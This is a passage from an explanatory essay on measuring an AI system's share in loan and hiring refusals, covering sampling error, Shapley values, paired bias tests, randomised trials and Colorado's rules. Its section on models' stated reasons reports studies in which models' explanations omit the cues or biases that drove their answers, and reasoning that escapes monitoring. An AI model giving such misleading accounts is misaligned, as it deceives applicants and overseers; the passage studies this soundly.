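Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same file can lead to an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. A sentence's contribution is then a change in probability:

contribution = P(refusal with the sentence) − P(refusal without it)

Suppose the bank runs the model 100 times on each version of a file and gets 70 refusals with a certain sentence and 40 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

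1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points, so the true difference probably lies between 17 and 43. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,900 runs of each version.

Even an exact figure of 30 points would not show whether the sentence was a but-for cause of the one refusal the applicant received. We can pair each run that includes the sentence with a run that doesn't, but the refusal rates are consistent with different pairings. If we pair every refusal without the sentence with a refusal that includes it, the sentence made the difference in 30 of the 70 refusals, or 43%. If we instead pair as many refusals with the sentence as possible with approvals without it, the sentence made the difference in 60 of the 70, or 86%.

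The bank could turn off the randomness so that the model always picks the most likely next word. Repeated runs would then give the same answer, but any measured contribution would be all or nothing. If the decision is a single word, a sentence that raises the chance of refusal from 40% to 70% would appear to decide the outcome, while one that raises it from 65% to 95% would appear to have no effect.

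Randomness in the model's output can also stop Shapley shares from adding up to the total. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that this can happen if the software runs the model afresh each time a combination comes up. The shares add up only because the value of each intermediate combination is added once and subtracted once, and two separate runs may give different values. With two sentences, if the refusal rate for the first alone is 52% in one calculation and 46% in the other, the sum of the shares is off by 3 percentage points.

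Storing and reusing each combination's result restores the sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model seem less random than it is. A bank could largely address this concern by storing the average of 100 runs for each combination and publishing the margin of error.

It would take a lot of computation, though. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, so testing each 100 times would take 102,400 runs for one refusal. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Baseline Shapley to financial text, also lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation. Naudot and colleagues try a version that reduces the computation by using overlapping groups of neighbouring inputs. For ten inputs in groups of three, it needs at most 64 combinations. However, the shares may no longer add up, and two inputs with identical effects can get different shares because of their positions in the text.

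### Asking the model for its reasons

The reasons a model gives for a refusal are another output, and they are useful as an account of the decision only if they name the facts that affected it. Asking for them takes a single run, but the answer may read like a finished refusal notice even if it omits those facts. Experimenters test the reasons by changing a fact, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the reasons mention that fact.

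In one of the first such studies, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. They found that the cues changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. That 44-point drop is far beyond the margin of error for 100 runs. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 cited age in most runs and never cited gender. After the swap, for example, one explanation for choosing the older woman was that her age probably gave her more experience.

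Matton and colleagues score a model's explanations by measuring how much each fact changes the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it, then calculating the correlation between the two. A score of 1 would mean that citations rise exactly in line with effects. On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges are too wide to rank the models. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were between 0.30 and 0.50. In one medical case, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers, but always mentioned the vital signs, which had about a fifth of that effect.

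A model can score fairly well even when its explanations usually leave out an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although its explanations mentioned the men's wealth, which had the second-largest effect, only 2% of the time.

Newer *reasoning models* write out long working before they answer, which might give a better record of what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and others tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the working showed that the model had used it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. Some models' working is therefore a much better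 record than the earlier results suggested, but the measured rates also depend on how the working is judged. In related work, three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An applicant would probably see only the model's final answer, not its working. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the two separately in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the final answer did not mention the hint, and in 11.8% neither the answer nor the working mentioned it. A bank that keeps the working therefore has better evidence than it gives the applicant, but still not a complete record.

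The closest experiment to a loan refusal is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026), which gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of each of 2,500 invented loan applications, differing only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, the explanation for the refusal treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, while the explanation for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths. When the two decisions differed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason.

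That last figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. The published significance level implies that about 350 decisions differed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The model answered each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and in those cases leaving out religion was correct. The study also can't be used to estimate how often stated reasons are right overall, because its method searches for influences that models don't mention. Of the table entries that show no hidden bias, 83% do so because the model cited the factor.

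A model's written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to its decisions as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Most loan files take less work than that, so a model could reach a decision without needing the reasons it writes down.

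A lender shouldn't copy a model's stated reasons into a refusal notice without checking them. The lender can change the facts the model names, one at a time, and run each version of the file many times to see whether refusals become less common. With four reasons, this takes 500 runs, 100 for the original file and 100 for each altered version. The lender can learn this way that a stated reason made no difference, but not whether the model left a reason out, and Regulation B forbids lenders to omit a principal reason.

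### Looking inside the model

*Thought Branches* (2025) studies a model's written reasoning by keeping the text up to a chosen sentence, having the model finish it many times, and recording how often it reaches each answer. Repeating this at different points shows where a hint affects the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. The effect might come from one flawed step or build up through small shifts in emphasis.

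Researchers can also intervene on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They told several models not to discriminate and gave them CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. In a simple set-up, the models treated the candidates almost equally. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this.

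They then recorded open-weight models' internal numbers as the models read a separate set of invented cases. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gave a direction in each model's internal space that tracks race or gender. As a model read each new CV, they shifted its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%.

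This kind of evidence can show how an input affects a decision. In another test, the CVs gave no name but mentioned either a historically Black college or a mainly White one. Changing the college changed the interview rate. Editing the race direction greatly reduced this gap, so much of the college's effect probably came from its association with race rather than from prestige or location.

The method has limits as a measure of contribution. The researchers had to decide in advance to look for race and gender, and they needed access to the model's internals, which a bank renting a model from another company may not have. Their results describe average gaps and don't explain why a particular candidate missed an interview. Even a complete trace of every internal step would not give each factor a unique share of the decision, because dividing the effects of interactions between factors would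 still require a convention.

### Changing one fact in many applications

Arcuschin's loan test and the CV experiments are *paired tests*, which compare applications that are identical except for one fact. They suit language models well because the tester needs no list of players and no access to the model's internals. They also make the comparison explicit, and anyone with the same model and files can check the result.

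Published results differ on which groups language models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names, whereas Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black candidates. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice between rating applicants one at a time and ranking them side by side affected the results about as much as race and gender did.

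A test that finds no bias in a model is therefore weak evidence about a bank that uses the same model with a different instruction. The bank has to test the instruction, file format and model version it actually uses. It should also make the test files look ordinary. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* cites work on charitable aid in which disparities grew several times larger when researchers disguised the test, perhaps because models had detected that the undisguised version was a test of bias.

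*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can signal class and culture as well as ancestry, so if a model decides differently for two names, the difference can't be attributed to race alone. The effect of changing a stated fact, such as a missed payment, is easier to interpret.

Paired tests are much better at finding small average effects than at explaining one refusal. The 3.7-point gap for religion was clear across 2,500 applications. For a single applicant with about a 50% chance of refusal, the bank would need about 1,400 runs of each version just to reduce the margin of error to 3.7 points. A test with 100 runs can easily detect a fact that changes the chance of refusal by 30 points, so the method is practical for the main reasons in a notice, but minor reasons require many more runs.

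Some organisations ask the model only for a summary, which a member of staff then reads. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varied the names on 1,073 invented CVs and generated nearly a million summaries. The bias came mainly from how the summaries evaluated the candidates. These summaries contain no score or recommendation to compare, and a paired test of them can't show whether a recruiter who read them would have decided differently.

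## Measuring the system's share when a person decides

A bank can rerun a language model on an altered file hundreds of times, but an underwriter would remember the file and what she decided last time. To find out how much a system's output contributed to a person's decision, researchers therefore have to compare similar cases, or ask the same person for a judgement before and after they see the output.

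### Hiding the score at random

The most direct method is to have the software score every application but show the score to the underwriter in only a random half of them. Chance alone determines which scores she sees, so the two halves should otherwise be alike:

effect = P(refusal | score shown) − P(refusal | score hidden)

Suppose the bank refuses 45% of applicants when the underwriter sees the score and 30% when she doesn't. Showing her the score then raises the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if each half of the trial has 1,000 applications. This figure does well on our five tests. The comparison is explicit, the result doesn't depend on how anyone groups the factors, and someone else could repeat the trial and find it wrong.

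Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge received the assessment. Overall, it made little difference to the judge's decisions. But there was suggestive evidence that it helped women avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions, whatever their risk, and made the judge stricter with men it rated as risky. If that pattern is real, the small average effect combines larger effects in opposite directions.

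Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomised trial of pretrial risk scores to test whether the recommendations made a judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail, which is money that a defendant must put up to be released. They could still have influenced those decisions. If a score changes 20 decisions in every 100, 10 for the better and 10 for the worse, accuracy stays the same.

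Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of a risk score for judges sentencing people for non-violent crimes. Sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low ones. Judges remained lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky largely because of their age. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Virginia didn't hide scores from judges at random, so the study depends more on assumptions than the Wisconsin trial does.

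*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. It studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. Albright estimates that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases, probably because a judge who releases someone and turns out to be wrong can point to the recommendation. A bank's system may therefore influence an underwriter more if it displays "refuse" than if it displays only a prediction such as "62%".

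Newer trials in hiring and medicine often test a whole way of working instead of a single output. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported a trial with 70,000 job applicants. Either an AI or a person conducted the interview, and human recruiters always made the decision. Recruiters offered jobs to 9.7% of applicants after an AI interview and 8.7% after a human one. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, the AI marked suspicious areas on the scans and also determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the group with the usual two readers. We can't tell from these rates how much of the difference came from radiologists responding to the marks.

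A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of a recommendation, though its participants have less at stake. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without a recommendation, people chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The figure could be lower for recruiters who have to work with the people they hire.

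All these designs need a decision-maker whose unaided judgement hasn't already been changed by the AI. A judge who sees the score in half of the cases may learn what raises it and apply that to the other half, which would make the score's effect look too small. Long use of a tool can make its effect look too large. In four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 22% of those performed without the tool afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may explain the fall. But if the tool weakened the doctors' skills, a trial that began at that point would count making up for that loss as part of the tool's benefit. "Without the AI" can mean without it today or without ever having had it, and a bank should say which it measured.

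### How far a person moves towards the advice

If the person gives a numerical judgement both before and after seeing the output, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose our underwriter first puts the applicant's risk at 30%, then sees the model's 62% and settles on 46%. Her weight of advice, the fraction of the distance she moved toward the model's estimate, is (46 − 30)/(62 − 30) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. In a 2019 experiment by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received the same advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the other.

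The measure describes a change in judgement, which may or may not change the decision. Here is what happens if the underwriter follows the bank's 40% cut-off:

| First estimate | Weight of advice | Final estimate | Decision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 36.4% | Approve, approve |
| 30% | 0.5 | 46% | Approve, refuse |
| 45% | 0.5 | 53.5% | Refuse, refuse |

The second and third rows have the same weight of advice, but the score changed the decision only in the second. For an underwriter who starts at 30%, any weight above about 0.31 turns an approval into a refusal.

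An average of 0.5 can mean that every underwriter moves halfway, or that half of them ignore the score and the rest copy it. The formula divides by zero when an underwriter's first estimate equals the model's 62%, so researchers have to leave those cases out. People also change their minds on a second reading. To allow for this, an experimenter can ask a comparison group to look at the file again without advice.

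### Why override rates mislead

Organisations more often report how frequently staff override the system. The rate is cheap to calculate, because the bank needs only the recommendation and the final decision, but it is a poor guide to influence. Compare two lenders that each handle 1,000 applications:

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which underwriters would disagree with the software if they had not seen its output | 100 | 20 |
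| Cases in which they give way to the software | 80 | 0 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |

Both lenders have an override rate of 2%, but the software changed 80 decisions at the first and none at the second, where underwriters and software simply agree about most applicants. A record of overrides doesn't contain the first row, which we need to tell the lenders apart. The same difficulty arose with the mortgage lenders, because their 91% agreement with their software was not far above chance.

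Office procedure can also produce a low override rate. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a written explanation and a manager's signature, busy staff will agree more often. In that case the system has influence, but much of it comes from whoever designed the procedure.

Measures based on information theory also have part of this weakness. The ResQu model computes the human's causal share in a joint decision from what the human adds beyond the automation. It would assign little or no share to an underwriter who works through every file herself and always reaches the software's answer.

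### People the reviewer never sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs. Software ranks them and forwards the top 50 to a recruiter, who hires 10, including 5 from outside the software's top 10. She has no chance to overrule the software about the other 950 applicants, who make up 96% of the 990 rejections, even though she seems to use her own judgement freely among the 50.

Comparing rejection rates would not reveal this influence. The employer has 10 jobs, so it rejects 990 people with or without the software, although the software may have changed who gets the jobs.

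The employer can test this by adding 50 random applicants from the excluded group to the recruiter's pile without marking them. If she shortlists 6 of the 50, about 12% of the excluded applicants, or 114 people, would have interested her if she had read their applications. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Few of those 114 would have got a job, because each would have had to displace someone else. The software therefore contributed much more to keeping them off the shortlist than to keeping them from getting a job.

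A ranked list that includes every applicant can still exclude some of them if the recruiter stops reading after two pages. Randomly shuffling part of the list would show how much an applicant's position matters, apart from their merits.

Colorado's draft presumption of material influence covered outputs that an organisation uses to screen what a decision-maker sees. But the Colorado Department of Law also noted that the act exempts tools people use solely to summarise, organise, route or present information for human review. This boundary will be hard to draw. A tool that "presents" 1,000 applications in order of merit does much the same as one that ranks them. A tool that summarises one CV admiringly and another coolly can influence a recruiter without producing a score, and its supplier would probably claim the exemption.

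SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the department to recognise that automated "out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. Suppose a bank's software approves the strongest applications and sends the rest to an underwriter, who refuses 30% of them. The software refuses nobody, but the applicants it sends to the underwriter face a 30% chance of refusal that automatically approved applicants avoid. SIFMA's argument is more persuasive if the underwriter judges each file afresh without knowing why it reached her. If she knows that every file she receives failed an automated check, the sorting itself gives her a kind of score.

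### From an average effect to one refusal

In the bank's trial, showing the score to underwriters raised refusals from 30% to 45%. An applicant refused by an underwriter who saw the score may ask whether the bank would otherwise have approved them. The trial shows only that the chance of this is at least one third, which is the 15-point increase divided by the 45% refused.

For every 100 applicants, the same results could arise in any of these ways:

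| Outcome for the applicant | Score never prevents a refusal | Score prevents 15 refusals | Score prevents 30 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with or without the score | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Refusal only with the score | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Refusal only without the score | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Approval with or without the score | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| **Share of refusals with the score that would otherwise have been approvals** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **All** |

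Every column gives 45 refusals with the score and 30 without it. A larger trial would measure the 45% and 30% rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show which column is true, because no bank can observe the same applicant both with and without the score. The paired runs of a language model had the same ambiguity.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the general limits in 2000. If p₁ is the refusal rate with the score and p₀ the rate without it, and p₁ is the higher of the two, then

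(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ P(approval without the score | refusal with it) ≤ min[1, (1 − p₀)/p₁]

Here the chance lies between one third and one. It equals one third only if the score never turns a refusal into an approval. That might be true of a fraud alarm, which can only count against people. It is unlikely to be true of a credit score, since a low estimated risk may lead an underwriter to approve someone they were about to refuse. Evidence from Virginia, and more tentatively from Wisconsin, suggests that risk scores make decisions harsher for some people and more lenient for others.

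Results for narrower groups can tighten the limits. Because the bank's software computed scores even when it hid them, the bank can analyse high-risk and low-risk applicants separately. Suppose each group is half of the total, and showing the score raises refusals from 35% to 75% among high-risk applicants but lowers them from 25% to 15% among low-risk ones. The overall refusal rates are still 30% without the score and 45% with it. For a high-risk applicant refused after the underwriter saw the score, the chance that the bank would otherwise have approved the loan now lies between 53% and 87%. The bank can therefore tell this applicant that seeing the score probably changed the decision, which it couldn't say from the overall averages.

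Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not a cause, so it matters in law whether the lower limit exceeds one half. It does only if the score more than doubles the refusal rate, and most useful tools will have smaller effects than that. American courts have often used the same arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. In the trial of AI interviews, the corresponding limits for someone who received an offer after an AI interview are about 11% and 100%, a range so wide that the person can learn almost nothing from it.

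### Shapley shares for an AI and its reviewers

A bank might still want to divide a refusal between its AI and its staff. We can treat each as a player and give a refusal the value 1. With one reviewer, the AI's Shapley value is one half whether the bank needs both flags or either is enough, as at the first two of our three banks. Adding a second reviewer changes the share in a way that depends on the bank's rule. In each row below, everyone has flagged the file:

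| When the bank refuses | AI's share | Would the bank have refused without the AI's flag? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and the only reviewer both flag | 1/2 | No |
| Either the AI or the only reviewer flags | 1/2 | Yes |
| The AI and both of two reviewers flag | 1/3 | No |
| Any one of the AI and two reviewers flags | 1/3 | Yes |
| The AI and at least one of two reviewers flag | 2/3 | No |

In the third row, each party completes the set in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third. With nine necessary reviewers, the AI's share would be one tenth, even though the refusal still would not have happened without its flag. In the last row, the reviewers can replace each other but nothing can replace the AI. This is the game with one left glove and two right gloves, where the AI holds the left glove.

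A bank could therefore cut the AI's reported share from one half to one third by requiring a second signature, without changing any decision. The share fails the test that a measure should resist the explaining party's choices. Like the 50% at the first two banks, it also doesn't show whether the AI's flag was needed.

The table also assumes that reviewers would flag the same files without seeing the AI's flag. Suppose a reviewer flags whatever the AI flags and nothing else. At a bank where either flag is enough, nobody would have flagged the file without the AI, so the AI's share is 100%, not one half. At a bank that needs both flags, the AI's share stays at one half, and the reviewer gets half the credit for the refusal even though she never makes a judgement of her own.

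To calculate the shares correctly, the bank must first find out what its reviewers decide when they can't see the system's output. It can then tell an applicant how often the output changes decisions without using the Shapley value, which adds only a convention for dividing the credit.

### Colorado's presumption and the Chamber's objection

The main issue in the dispute over Colorado's rules was this lack of knowledge about reviewers. The August draft presumed that a score was a material influence on a decision if the decision-maker had seen it and it was "consistent with the outcome."

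The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected twice. In September, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argued that a person may reach the same result as the system from separate evidence. In October, Crenshaw wrote that the condition "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises accuracy, because a competent reviewer will often agree with a good tool.

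The objection is right as a point about evidence. Suppose an underwriter would match the software in 85 of 100 cases without seeing its output, and changes her decision to match it in 12 of the other 15. Her decision then matches the output in 97 cases, but the output changed her decision in only 12 of them, or about one in eight. Although she defers to the software in four out of five disagreements, a match is still weak evidence that the output changed her decision in any particular case. If she would have matched the software in only 50 cases without seeing its output, and deferred to it in 40 of the other 50, the output would have changed 40 of the 90 matching decisions. A match is therefore least informative when person and tool are both accurate, as Crenshaw says.

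However, a presumption can be justified even if it isn't true in most cases, because it also determines who must produce the evidence. Unlike the applicant, the bank has the records, can hide scores from underwriters at random, and can ask them for a judgement before they see the score. If applicants had to prove that the score influenced the decision, few would succeed, and banks would have good reason not to collect the data.

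The Chamber's proposed replacement would test whether the decision-maker has authority and understanding, reviews other information independently and can reject the result. It has the same weakness as Standard 2, because an underwriter could meet every condition and still change her mind whenever she saw a high score.

Lenders mainly feared that the rules would cover nearly everything. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) argued that under Standard 1, almost every model output in lending would count as material, even where independent factors drove the decision, and urged the department to adopt Standard 2.

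Consumer groups had the opposite worry. In July, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (2026) applauded the department for using its rulemaking power to support consumer protection. By late October, EPIC, a privacy research centre, had called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that organisations could use some provisions to evade responsibility. That concern has some basis, since the rebuttal conditions have the same weakness as the Chamber's test.

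The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, dropped the match condition, so it no longer infers causation from correlation. But this doesn't help the Chamber's independent reviewer, because the presumption now begins as soon as the organisation reviews the output. It is sensible to accept a decision against the output as rebuttal evidence, since a score that recommended approval is unlikely to have caused a refusal. Such evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the output can still influence a decision that goes against it. For example, an underwriter who planned to lend €20,000 might offer €5,000 after seeing a score that recommended lending nothing.

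The rules may also happen to produce useful evidence. Staney reports that an applicant can ask for a human review of the decision, which the organisation must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". Each review is a second decision made without the tool. If reviewers reverse 30% of refusals, the original decisions deserve a closer look. But the reversal rate doesn't measure the AI's contribution, because the applicants who ask for a review probably have the best cases, they may send in new documents, and a reviewer who knows about the refusal may hesitate to overturn it. The Chamber asked the department to say that confirming a decision doesn't by itself mean the reviewer failed to conduct a meaningful review. That is correct, for the same reason that a decision matching the software's output doesn't prove the software influenced it.

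### A judgement recorded first

The best evidence about a single decision is a judgement that the reviewer records before seeing the system's output. Only Standard 1 of the August draft listed such a judgement as grounds for rebuttal. If our underwriter writes "refuse" before she sees the 62%, and would have stood by that answer without it, the score was not a but-for cause of the refusal. If she switches from "approve" to "refuse" after seeing the score, and received no other new information, it very probably was. Neither conclusion requires an average from other applicants.

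The underwriter's first judgement has to be honest and recorded before the software can influence it. An underwriter who knows that the bank wants to avoid Colorado's rules could enter "refuse" for every doubtful file and revise it later. A first judgement also has little value if the software had already sorted the file into a pile marked "high risk". Time stamps help establish the order of events, and a regulator can check whether first judgements look genuine by comparing them with decisions made when the bank hid the score altogether.

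Asking for a first judgement also changes how people work. An underwriter who has already chosen "approve" may stick to it where she would otherwise have followed the score. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar also ran a randomised trial with loan committees at a Colombian bank and found that members put in more effort just from knowing that a credit score would arrive later. A first judgement may therefore be better than the one the same person would have made without a scoring system.

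A bank could require a first judgement in a random tenth of cases, rather than in every file, and calculate how often underwriters switch to the software's answer. This would give it individual evidence for those applicants and a well-founded estimate for the others. But a bank might hesitate to keep such records. The Chamber's September letter opposed detailed records of human reviews partly because they could expose companies in future litigation, and a log of approvals that turned into refusals would help a claimant's lawyer.

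### Can a role be "significantly larger" without a ratio?

Under Standard 2, an output could be too minor to count if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". The Chamber wanted to base the whole presumption on this comparison.

Sometimes we can tell which factor mattered more without calculating a ratio. Suppose the underwriter would have refused the application at any score, but would have approved it if the applicant's proof of income had been in order. Her refusal depended on the proof of income rather than the score, so the proof played the larger role on any sensible scale. If she would have refused only because of the score, whatever else was in the file, then the score clearly played the larger role.

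The comparison fails when changing either the AI's or the reviewer's contribution would have altered the decision. At the third of our banks, with a cut-off of 40, the refusal depended on both the AI's 20 points and the reviewer's 30. To say whether 30 is *significantly* more than 20, someone has to set a margin, as a ratio or a difference on some scale. Even then, the margin would not mean much, because the bank could change those totals by moving the start of the scale.

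The result also depends on how we group the other factors. Suppose a score adds 30 points to an underwriter's assessment, and seven facts in the file add 10 each. The score counts three times as much as any single fact, but less than half as much as all seven together. The draft compared the output with "other relevant factors" without saying whether to take them one at a time or all together. Taken together, they would make almost any output minor if the file contained enough of them.

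Another problem is that the model's output and the underwriter's other information are not independent. She and the model both read the same credit report, so the missed payment reaches her directly and again through the model's 62%. A lawyer for the bank would count the missed payment as other information, while a lawyer for the applicant would count it as part of the model's output.

A trial could replace the comparison with something measurable. The bank could hide the score in some cases and, where the law and fairness to applicants allow, another item such as the applicant's covering letter in others. If hiding the score changed the refusal rate by 15 percentage points and hiding the letter changed it by 2, the score would have the larger average effect, and nobody would have to divide a refusal into shares. The department could also drop the comparison with other factors, ask how often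 reviewers' decisions change when they see the output, and set a rate above which the output counts as material. That threshold would be a policy choice, but an organisation could test whether its own rate exceeded it.
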